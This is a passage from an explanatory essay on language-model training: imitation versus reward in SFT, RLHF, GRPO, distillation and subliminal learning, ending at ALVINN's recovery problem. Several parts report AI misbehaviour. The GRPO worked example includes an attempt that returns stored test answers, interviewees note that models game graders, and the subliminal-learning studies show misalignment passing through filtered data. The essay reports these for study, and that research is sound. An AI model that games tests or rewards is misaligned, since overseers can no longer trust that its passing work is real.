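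Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the idea of superficial cues more thoroughly, using smaller models that they trained on Centaur's data. They removed information from 27 experiments and measured how much of the models' advantage over random guessing remained:

| What the model received | Share of advantage remaining |
|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 |
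| Text without the instructions | 0.84 |
| Text with vague placeholders for what participants saw and the feedback they got | −0.12 |
| Past choices, with minimal instructions | −0.26 |

A negative number means the model did worse than guessing. Liu and Ding were therefore right that instructions matter little, but past choices are not enough on average. The models also depend heavily on what participants saw and were told during the task. Oh and Gobet also found that models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, the larger models did clearly better, and only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning. Learning how people behave in a known experiment seems much easier than learning how they would behave in a new one.

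Centaur can also be unlike people in obvious ways. O'Grady (2025) reported in a news article for *Science* that critics had found that it recalled too many digits and gave superhuman reaction times. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's choices doesn't show that a system reaches them in a human way. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that the same method would probably work on any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not humans produced it. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) describes Centaur as doing the same task in every experiment, completing a story about a participant, which is close to the simulator account. Oh and Gobet agree that prediction isn't explanation. The practical difficulty for safety is that two systems can make the same choice in every recorded situation and still choose differently in an unrecorded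 one.

The assistants that people use have had further training, which appears to make them less like people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a larger collection of experiments with 208,021 participants. In almost every direct comparison, a model straight from pretraining predicted human responses better than the version its developers had turned into an assistant or a reasoning model. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for assistants and 0.14 for reasoning models, but larger in newer models. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap for assistants grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

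The gap was widest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that pretraining captures people's biases and shortcuts, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality, education and other details hardly improved its predictions, so describing a person in the prompt doesn't restore the model's resemblance to people, at least for individuals. Further training doesn't have to reduce that resemblance. Centaur's additional training was on more human behaviour, so it predicted people better than its starting model by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it had not trained on.

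## Demonstrations and rewards in the later training of language models

A language model that has only been pretrained continues documents, which doesn't always help the user. Given the question "How do I descale a kettle?", it might write another question, because web pages often list several in a row. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which is all the training after pretraining. This includes training the model to copy chosen answers and rewarding it for answers it produces itself. The balance has shifted a long way towards rewards since 2022.

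### Answers that people write

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the part of later training that relies on imitation. Developers pair prompts with good answers and train the model to predict each answer token by token, using the same loss as in pretraining. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, contractors wrote answers by hand. This counts as imitation on all three of the earlier questions, because the target is what a contractor wrote, the loss measures how closely the model matches it, and the output replaces the contractor's work. Whom the model imitates is also clearer than in pretraining. The demonstrators were a small team following OpenAI's guidelines, so the model should act roughly like a conscientious contractor.

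A good demonstration takes a long time to write, and the writer has to be able to do the task. Judging answers is easier. Many people who couldn't write a clear explanation of inflation can tell which of two is clearer.

### Answers that people compare

OpenAI used this in the next stage of InstructGPT's training. The model wrote several answers to the same prompt, contractors ranked them, and OpenAI trained another network, called a reward model, to predict the rankings. A reward model gives each answer a score r. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

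P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If people choose answer A over answer B 73 times in 100, the reward model fits their choices best when it scores A about 1 point higher than B. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. Some later methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs of answers, as Cohere did for translation.

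A preference is a human judgement rather than a demonstration, because the contractor who picks answer A hasn't written it and might never write anything like it. The reward model does imitate people in the broad sense, since its targets are human choices and its output replaces a rater's. The language model trained against it doesn't imitate the raters. If it copied their choices, it would give answer A 73% of the time and B 27%. RL instead moves it towards giving A every time, and then towards anything that scores higher, including answers no contractor has seen. The reward model plays much the same role as the click predictor described earlier.

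Developers often limit how far the model can move. InstructGPT's training included a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model, measured by KL divergence. If β is the strength of the penalty, the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty is

π(y) ∝ π_SFT(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where y is an answer and π_SFT(y) is the probability that the SFT model gives it. Suppose the SFT model gives A 10% of the time and B 90%, and A scores 1 higher. With β at 0.5, A's weight is 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74 against 0.9 for B, so the trained model gives A about 45% of the time. With β at 0.1, it gives A more than 99.9% of the time. How much of the contractors' example survives therefore depends heavily on a number that the developer chooses.

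### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can judge a model's output. It can compare the last line of a mathematical solution with the known answer, or run code against a set of tests, and developers can use the result as the reward. People choose the problems and often write the tests, but nobody has to demonstrate or rate a solution. The training target is not a record of anyone solving the problems, and training scores only the result, but the output still replaces a programmer's work. A chess program trained only on wins and losses is the same in these respects.

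*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer Moonshot, describes a model that learns from both kinds of reward. Moonshot uses rule-based rewards for reasoning and agentic tasks (in which the model takes actions such as searching or running programs) wherever a program can verify the solution. For more open-ended work, it uses language models to score qualities such as helpfulness and level of detail. Moonshot sets the scoring criteria, so some of the human judgement in these scores is the company's own.

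### One update with eight attempts

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a common way to turn such rewards into training. Suppose the task is to write a function that finds the median of a list of numbers, and the reward is 1 if the function passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. The model writes eight attempts:

| Attempt | What the function does | Reward | Reward minus the mean |
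|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorts the list and takes the middle correctly | 1 | +0.625 |
| 2 | Returns the average instead | 0 | −0.375 |
| 3 | Takes the middle without sorting | 0 | −0.375 |
| 4 | Sorts the list and takes the middle correctly | 1 | +0.625 |
| 5 | Goes wrong on lists of even length | 0 | −0.375 |
| 6 | Crashes on a list of one number | 0 | −0.375 |
| 7 | Recognises the test lists and returns stored answers | 1 | +0.625 |
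| 8 | Returns the average instead | 0 | −0.375 |

The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Training raises the probability of every token in attempts 1, 4 and 7, with a weight of 0.625, and lowers the probability of every token in the other five, with a weight of 0.375. Training compares each attempt only with others at the same task, so the model isn't penalized just because a problem is hard. The original version of GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, while Moonshot's method only subtracts the mean.

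For example, if a network has a 0.375 probability of choosing an approach that passes and otherwise chooses one that fails, a single update with a step size of 1 raises that probability to about 0.49. Real training takes many far smaller steps over many problems.

Attempt 7 is reinforced as much as the two honest solutions, because the reward depends only on the tests. As with the help desk's unanswered tickets, RL makes a trick more common as long as its reward stays above average. This is one way a model could come to seek rewards for their own sake.

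The method learns nothing when all eight attempts get the same reward, because every number in the last column is then zero. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a group of eight has less than a 1% chance of including a success. Pretraining and SFT therefore have to make the model good enough to succeed sometimes before RL can improve it much. *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush), which describes a programming model from the software company Cursor, reports that lowering the pretraining loss improved performance after RL. Better imitation made the later rewards more useful, at least for programming, but this result doesn't show how far RL adds abilities that the earlier training didn't supply.

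Moonshot's training objective also penalises movement, but measures it from the version of the model that wrote the attempts. This keeps each update small. After a thousand updates, the model can still be far from the SFT model, because the version it is compared with changes too. This kind of penalty makes training more stable, but it doesn't hold the model to human behaviour as a penalty measured from a fixed model might.

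Developers can also discard a model's failed attempts and fine-tune it on the successful ones. Moonshot does this with attempts from visual RL and calls it rejection-sampling fine-tuning. This counts as supervised fine-tuning and uses the ordinary cloning loss, but the examples are the model's own attempts, selected by their results. The labels "supervised fine-tuning" and "reinforcement learning" therefore don't reliably show whether a system copies people.

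### What became of human demonstrations

Moonshot built K2.5's supervised fine-tuning data from the answers of its earlier models and in-house specialist models. People annotated some of the data, and several rounds of checks followed. The training target is therefore mostly a model's answer, as in DeepSeek-V4's distillation stage.

*Kimi K2.5* also reports that adding visual demonstrations designed by people made the model generalise worse. Moonshot wanted to teach the model to use tools on pictures, for example to measure an object before answering a question about its size. Other developers had used worked examples that people annotated by hand or produced with careful prompts. Moonshot considered these too uniform, since they often covered only simple diagrams and a few operations such as cropping, rotating and flipping. It instead fine-tuned the model on text alone, with short Python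 programs standing in for the image tools, and then used RL on visual problems with checkable answers.

This is only suggestive evidence against human demonstrations. Moonshot calls the experiments preliminary and says a lack of good visual data might explain the result. A larger and more varied set of examples could have done better. The model does seem to have learned something general from the RL stage, because it also improved on text-only tests after visual training. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 84.3% to 86.4%.

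The market for training data has also moved toward reinforcement learning (RL). Scale AI supplies data to developers including Google DeepMind and Meta. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes Chetan Rane, the company's head of product for agents and RL environments, as saying that more than half of its training work involved RL, compared with probably less than a quarter six months earlier. An environment is a practice version of a task, such as a mock banking website, in which a model can try things and receive a score. Rane's job is to sell these environments, so he has an interest in saying that customers want them. His figure also covers only Scale's work, and a laboratory could buy many environments from Scale while getting its demonstrations elsewhere.

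Interviews with 18 people at environment companies and AI laboratories give some support to his account. In *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain found that mathematics and coding tasks came first, and that demand was growing for office work such as using Salesforce, filing reports and editing spreadsheets. A leading concern was that models game the graders. Some interviewees sell environments too, so the interviews aren't fully independent of the vendors' interest.

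An expert can contribute to training in different ways. An accountant hired by a laboratory to help a model prepare tax returns, for example, could complete 50 returns herself as demonstrations. She could write a rubric, a list of points for a grader to check, such as whether the return claims an allowance the client is entitled to. Or she could help build an environment with a client's receipts, tax software and a program that compares the final figure with the correct one. Only the completed returns record how an accountant works. With a rubric or an environment, training would reward the model for reaching the right figure even if it used a method that no accountant would.

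The interviews and Scale's figure suggest that laboratories are buying more environments, but neither shows how they divide their spending among environments, rubrics and demonstrations. Buying more environments does not make human expertise less important, because more of that expertise now goes into deciding what counts as success. This can be difficult. For example, Moonshot wanted K2.5 to divide large jobs among several helper models, so it added a reward for creating helpers. That reward alone would have encouraged the model to create helpers with nothing useful to do, so Moonshot also rewarded finished subtasks. It gradually reduced both rewards to zero so that the final model would be optimized only for the quality of the overall result.

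Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes using interactions with real users as reward signals, and releasing an improved version of its programming model several times a day. Training uses the users' reactions to the model's work to determine which of its actions to encourage, so the model isn't learning to do what the users do, even though the interactions are records of human behaviour.

### How to count the compute

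RL's share of the training compute is one measure of how far the balance has moved towards rewards. The standard estimate for training a network with N active parameters on T tokens is 6NT arithmetic operations. (Active parameters are those the network uses for a given token, which in many large models is a small fraction of the total.)

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) extends this estimate to GRPO. Generating the attempts takes roughly 2N operations per token, running a reference copy of the model on them takes another 2N, and the update takes the usual 6N, for a total of about 10N per token. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) also includes the compute used for scoring, which is negligible when the reward comes from a simple rule but can be substantial when another network grades the attempts.

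Suppose each of the eight attempts at a hard problem runs to 10,000 tokens. The group then takes as much compute as pretraining on about 133,000 tokens. Pretraining would have given the model 133,000 chances to compare its prediction with the real next token, while the group produces eight scores, or roughly one for every 17,000 predictions. Ord similarly says in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as next-token prediction. A model that spent half its compute on RL therefore probably got far less than half of its knowledge from it, though RL might still greatly affect how the model uses that knowledge.

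### From one per cent to most of the total

The first reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, used very little of their training compute on RL. Ord, writing in November 2025, puts their total training compute at something like 1.01 times that of pretraining, which would make RL about 1% of the total. OpenAI's o3 had roughly ten times as much RL as its predecessor, o1. If o1 was at 1.01, o3 would have been at about 1.1, with RL at 9% of the total. Ord's numbers are illustrative because OpenAI removed the absolute figures from its published charts.

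A much larger increase followed in July 2025, when xAI's launch video for its Grok 4 model included a chart suggesting that RL had used about as much compute as pretraining. Ord didn't think OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had quite reached that point by November, but he expected they were close. He also argued that RL would soon become too expensive to expand at the same pace. Using ten times as much RL adds only 9% to the total training cost when RL starts at 1% of pretraining, but multiplies that cost by 5.5 when the two start out equal.

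Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, replied that there is little data on how RL scales and that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. If so, counting operations understates how much reward training has grown, because the same amount of compute now achieves more.

Cursor has been unusually open about how much compute it uses for training. It builds its Composer models, which write and edit code, by further training existing models. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), published in February, describes running RL 20 times further than for the previous version, on the same pretrained model. Post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model had. Composer 2 followed in March, starting from Kimi K2.5. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model went into that base, according to The Indian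 Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). For Composer 2.5, released in May, Cursor says its own training accounted for 85% of the compute.

The 85% figure covers "additional training and RL" together, not RL alone. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 followed the recipe for Composer 2, which begins with continued pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code. Continued pretraining counts as imitation because it is also next-token prediction.

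Some of Cursor's training during RL was also a kind of copying. When the model made a mistake, such as calling a tool that wasn't available, Cursor inserted a short hint into the text at that point. It then trained the model without the hint to match the probabilities the model gave with it. Here the model learns from itself rather than from a person or a final score. RL's share of Composer 2.5 is therefore less than 85%, but the published figure doesn't show how much less.

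Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters and learned from about 30 trillion tokens over two rounds of pretraining. At six operations per parameter per token, pretraining took roughly 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If that was the other 15% of the total compute, Cursor's own training took about 3.3 × 10²⁵. A developer can use several times as much compute after pretraining as during it, although Cursor was specialising a model for programming, and a general assistant might need a different balance. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI.

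The split of spending between pretraining and RL may differ from the split of operations. Chips sit idle much of the time when a model writes text one token at a time, so Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that hardware runs at 15–35% of its peak speed in pretraining and only 5–20% in RL. At the midpoints of those ranges, an operation costs twice as much in RL as in pretraining, so if both used the same number of operations, RL would account for two-thirds of their combined cost. Epoch AI also estimates that final training runs used a minority of research compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The experiments that used the rest could have had a different balance of imitation and reward.

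### The disclosures of late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic published an unusual amount of data about their training at the end of 2026, though mostly about pretraining. In November, OpenAI released a chart of its models' pretraining loss over time. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December with a similar curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification that this total includes post-training and RL, but the total doesn't show how much went to each. Laboratories usually keep even the total secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* notes. xAI's chart and Cursor's statements are therefore unusually direct evidence on the split, although the chart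 gives no exact figures.

Pretraining loss does provide indirect evidence, because RL doesn't affect it. Two models with the same loss and very different abilities must therefore differ mainly in what happened after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the comparison that Kaplan made for several OpenAI models, using an index that combines many tests of ability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
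|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3 scored higher. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are probably the same pretrained model with different later training, since SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

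RL's direct effect on the model's ability can't explain all of these gains. Post-training also includes SFT, and Ord attributes most of the improvement in early reasoning models to the longer chains of reasoning that RL made useful, which use compute every time someone runs the model. Still, gains this large without any improvement in predicting human text show that developers had found a way to make models more capable that didn't depend on better imitation.

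*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then began to fall again with GPT-5.3. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the company's models started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics once it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Those models also had post-training, so the lower loss may not be the only cause.

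## Models trained on the output of other models

Training a model on text that another model wrote is still imitation learning, with a machine as the demonstrator. In this method, called distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the output of a teacher model. Developers now use it at every stage of language-model training. Pretraining data can include trillions of machine-written tokens, and supervised fine-tuning often uses a stronger model's answers. Some developers finish with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and they use the teacher's probabilities to correct it token by token.

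### Machine-written text in pretraining

Synthetic data is training data that a model has written or rewritten. Developers use it partly because good human writing is limited and training on the same text repeatedly brings diminishing returns. Moonshot's report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes having a language model reword factual text written by people, using different styles and perspectives, then checking that each version kept the original meaning. In a trial with an early version of the model, ten passes over the original text gave 23.8% accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, while one pass over ten different rewrites gave 28.9%.

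Some developers disclose how much synthetic text they use. About 45% of the Institute of Foundation Models' main pretraining data, or 10 trillion tokens, is machine-written. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes generating more than 8 trillion tokens for a 20-trillion-token mix, which would be about 40% of the mix if all of them were used. Most of the generated text was rewritten web pages. *It's All Training* (2026) describes an entirely synthetic pretraining collection built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, although its example model has only 600 million parameters.

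A student trained on rewritten Wikipedia articles stays fairly close to a human source, but much of the Institute's synthetic text has no human original. Two openly published models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, solved about 250 million mathematics problems, and GPT-OSS-120B generated 259 million programming tasks. The Institute didn't check most of the solutions, because it accepts some wrong ones among many good ones. The student therefore learns to predict these two models' reasoning, including their mistakes. Both are reasoning models, which developers usually train with RL.

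A teacher model's mannerisms can also get into the data. GPT-OSS-120B ended 73% of its programming tasks with "Good luck!", often followed by a rocket emoji. The Institute easily removed these endings because anyone reading the data could see them.

Models trained only on web pages also learn from the output of other models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained text that AI had written or edited in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. These figures count pages rather than words, and they include pages that a person wrote and a model only tidied up, so they don't show what fraction of web text is machine-written. Still, a developer who wants only human writing increasingly has to filter out AI text.

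### Answers from a stronger model

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer can replace the contractor's answer with a stronger model's without changing the loss function. GPT-OSS-120B wrote most of the answers for the Institute's previous model, K2-V2. The demonstrations can also be long sequences of actions. *Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows* (2026) trains students on 7,611 records of Moonshot's Kimi K3 searching for information. This is imitation learning in the narrow sense, since each search affects what the model sees next. A student trained on all the records answered 66.4% of a set of difficult search questions correctly, compared with 63.6% for one trained on 2,200. Scores varied between repeated runs by almost as much as this difference, so the benefit of the extra records is uncertain.

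As in pretraining, the student model learns only from text it did not generate, so its own mistakes can lead it into contexts unlike those it saw in training. On-policy distillation addresses this by also training the student on text it generates itself.

### How DeepSeek-V4 combines its specialists

DeepSeek uses on-policy distillation to combine several specialist models into DeepSeek-V4. After pretraining, it trains a separate model for each field, such as mathematics, coding, agentic tasks and following instructions. Each specialist goes through supervised fine-tuning on examples from its field and then RL with GRPO. DeepSeek also uses different RL settings for three levels of reasoning effort, so that some specialists learn to answer briefly and others to work at length.

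The previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then had a stage of RL on a mixture of tasks. DeepSeek "entirely replaced" this stage with on-policy distillation, in which a single student learns from more than ten specialists. The loss is a weighted sum of KL divergences:

L = Σ wᵢ × KL(π_student ‖ π_teacher i)

Here wᵢ is the weight of teacher i. The student is meant to learn from whichever specialist suits the task, such as the coding specialist for programming problems. The order inside the brackets matters because this version of KL divergence averages over the student's outputs instead of the teacher's.

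Suppose the student is writing a function to find a median, and has so far written "To find the median, first". For simplicity, suppose that only three words could come next:

| Next word | Student's probability (s) | Coding teacher's probability (t) | s × ln(s / t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sort | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.235 |
| average | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.555 |
| count | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.32, which is the divergence from the coding teacher at this word. If a writing specialist also had a weight of 0.1 and a divergence of 0.04, and the coding teacher had the remaining 0.9, the loss would be

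0.9 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.04 ≈ 0.29

Training lowers the total penalty mainly by making "average" less likely and "sort" more likely. The largest penalties go to words that have a high probability under the student model but a low one under the teacher. If the teacher gave "average" a probability of 0.001, that word alone would add about 2.4 to the total.

The student writes the text itself for two reasons. First, computing a divergence that averages over the student's choices requires samples of those choices. Second, it avoids the mismatch that affects training on a teacher's finished answers. If the student mistakenly writes "average", the teacher's probabilities for the following words can show it how to recover. The teacher's own solutions might never contain that mistake, so the student couldn't learn the recovery from them.

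Earlier versions of the method usually used only the word the student chose. In the example, this would give an estimate of −0.47 for "sort" or 1.39 for "average". The estimates average 0.32 over many attempts, but each one is noisy. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable, so it compares the probabilities of every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000.

Distillation also gives much more frequent feedback than the RL that produced the specialists, because the teacher gives a full set of probabilities at every token. But the distillation loss depends entirely on those probabilities, which the teacher learned partly from rewards, and doesn't measure whether the finished function works.

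DeepSeek also reduced the role of people in providing those rewards. For work that a program can't easily check, it replaces the usual reward model with the model being trained, which judges answers against a rubric. RL trains that model both to answer and to judge. DeepSeek reports needing only a "minimal set of diverse human annotations". On these tasks, the specialists learn mostly from a model's ratings of model-written answers, and the final student then copies the specialists.

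### Copying what rewards have taught

Several other developers released similar designs in 2026. *Motif 3* (2026) describes training one student on the probabilities of seven specialists, without task rewards. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses twelve specialists and argues that adding task rewards would be largely redundant, because each specialist's probabilities already reflect the rewards it trained on. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines only two models, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The Institute of Foundation Models instead merged the weights of its largest model's specialists, which took a few minutes, and used distillation from several teachers only for its smallest model.

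These final stages count as imitation under the second of the three earlier questions, because training scores how closely the student matches a target, but not under the first, because the target isn't a record of human behaviour. A coding specialist that had learned to return stored answers to the tests, as in the earlier GRPO example, would give that trick a high probability. A student that matched the specialist perfectly would use the trick as often, even though nobody had rewarded the student for passing a test.

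Developers also have a practical reason to choose teachers trained with reinforcement learning (RL). *Train4Merge* (2026) compared specialist teachers trained with RL to ones trained with supervised fine-tuning, and the RL teachers produced stronger students in all three fields it tested. RL had changed the teachers' weights less than supervised fine-tuning had, which may have made them easier for the student to imitate.

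Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, go further and treat this kind of imitation as a form of RL. Written out, the divergence has two parts:

KL(π_student ‖ π_teacher) = −E[log π_teacher] − H(π_student)

The expectation E averages over the student's choices, and H is their entropy, which measures how varied they are. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising the log-probability that the teacher gives to the student's words, plus a bonus for variety. The teacher acts as a reward model, although it wasn't trained as one.

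This view helps explain what distillation did in Cui and colleagues' experiments on competition mathematics. In one pairing, distillation raised the student's accuracy from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. But the original student caught up when allowed 256 attempts at each problem. After drawing more samples and checking the solutions by hand, the researchers found no problem that only the distilled student could solve. Distillation had made the student more likely to produce solutions it could already find, much as RL tends to do. These students had only about 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 100 rounds, so a longer run or a different teacher might add new abilities.

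In a second pairing, 99.4% of the student's answers after training ran on until they hit the length limit, and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher reached the limit in only 2.1% of its own answers, and none were severely repetitive. But it gave relatively high probabilities to long, repetitive text the student had written, presumably because the next line of a repeating passage is easy to predict. The student had learned to write text that the teacher gave high probability, rather than text like the teacher's own. Leaving answers that hit the limit out of training reduced the problem. So a teacher that writes good answers itself can still cause bad behaviour in a student when it scores the student's answers.

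*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes on-policy distillation as unconditional imitation, because it pulls the student towards the teacher whether or not the student's answer is right. In their tests, distillation improved students quickly and then stalled, while RL improved them more slowly but for longer. They got better results by using RL on the students' attempts and letting the teacher adjust how much credit each token received in the successful ones. With this method, one student averaged about 59% accuracy across mathematics tests, compared with 56% for distillation alone. Developers who adopt such a method would be mixing rewards back into the final stage of training.

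Distillation strengthens Christiano's claim that imitation is common if one counts training methods, but weakens it if one counts human demonstrations. DeepSeek-V4's training, for example, ends with imitation in place of the RL stage used for DeepSeek-V3.2. But safety arguments that rely on human-like behaviour get little support from a student that copies an RL-trained specialist, because at best the student does what the specialist would do.

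### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher model can pass on a trait through text that shows no sign of it, so inspecting the text and removing anything a careful person wouldn't write may not keep the student model from learning the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published the full version of their study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in 2026.

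In the simplest experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything besides numbers and punctuation, and kept 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these examples, without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the model said "owl" 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time after it. Fine-tuning on numbers generated without the owl instruction had no such effect.

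The same thing happened with misalignment, a more worrying trait. The researchers used as the teacher a copy of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on insecure code, with the same broad effect on its character that Marks and colleagues discuss. It produced lists of numbers, and the researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Students of aligned teachers did so less than 1% of the time. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions that another model judged harmless. The student still gave misaligned answers, some of which recommended murder, about 8% of the time.

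The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano didn't reliably affect a student built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, did influence each other. This suggests that the numbers didn't contain a readable message about owls, since other models should have been able to detect one. Showing GPT-4.1 nano the numbers in its prompt, without training it on them, also had no effect.

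Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that suggests why a shared starting point matters. The idea is easiest to see with squared error. Suppose the teacher got its trait from a small change εv to the weights that it shares with the student. On any set of inputs, its outputs now differ from the student's by about εJv, where the matrix J describes how those outputs respond to changes in the weights. A training step of size η towards the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights by ηεJᵀJv. To see whether this movement goes in the same direction as the teacher's change, take their dot product:

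v · (ηεJᵀJv) = ηε‖Jv‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. Normally it moves at least partly in the same direction, and so picks up some of the trait. The proof covers one small step from identical weights, and it doesn't establish how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps or which traits will transfer.

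Later studies differ on how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small addition to the model's weights instead of the weights themselves. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when the test used the same background instructions as its training, but in only 13% without those instructions, compared with 9% for the original model.

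Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect after training all the weights, though in a much smaller model with 160 million parameters. They also found that a shared starting point makes transfer much stronger but isn't strictly necessary. They compared each student with students of teachers that had no special preference:

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every comparison student | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
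|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order of pretraining data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

The last column leaves out students that showed no clear effect, so the average transfer between unrelated models is even smaller. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that ordinary prose can carry traits between different architectures better than numbers can. It also reports that in a chain of students, each trained on the output of the one before, a trait that reaches the first student fades only slowly.

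On-policy distillation also transmitted preferences, even though the student wrote all the text and Tang and colleagues removed passages that mentioned the favoured animal. The preferences were transmitted through the teacher's probabilities. A teacher that favoured bears ranked bear-related words among its ten most likely next words over a hundred times as often as the original model did. Removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer but didn't eliminate it.

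Most of these experiments concern a favourite animal, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that they don't show whether the student acquires the preference or just a tendency to mention the animal. The misalignment results are harder to explain that way, but they come from simple prompts and teachers that were deliberately made misaligned, so they don't show how often an ordinary training run would transmit something harmful.

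The conditions that favour transfer are nevertheless common. *Train4Merge* describes specialists and a student that start from the same checkpoint, and DeepSeek's specialists all come from one base model. If RL taught one specialist a bad habit, the habit could pass to the final model through training on unrelated tasks. Cloud and colleagues therefore recommend that safety evaluations also examine where a model and its training data came from. For a distilled model, that means finding out which rewards its teachers trained on, as well as reading their outputs.

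## Self-driving cars

Driving brings back the human demonstrator, and it is the standard example of how imitation in the narrow sense can fail over many steps.

### ALVINN and the recovery problem

The best-known early system is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. Bagnell treats it as the founding work of imitation learning, but the original version didn't copy a driver. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes supervised training on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each labelled with the calculated curve that would bring the van back to the centre of the road. The network then drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through woods.

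Pomerleau already saw a problem with training on real driving instead. A competent driver stays near the middle of the road, so a network trained only on competent driving never learns how to get back there.

A later version did learn from a person. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes training the network on a driver's steering for about five minutes, after which it could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. To teach the network to recover when off course, he shifted each camera image in software to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.75 metres to the left or right, and adjusted the driver's steering direction to match. So only one training target in 15 was exactly what the driver had done.

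### How small errors grow

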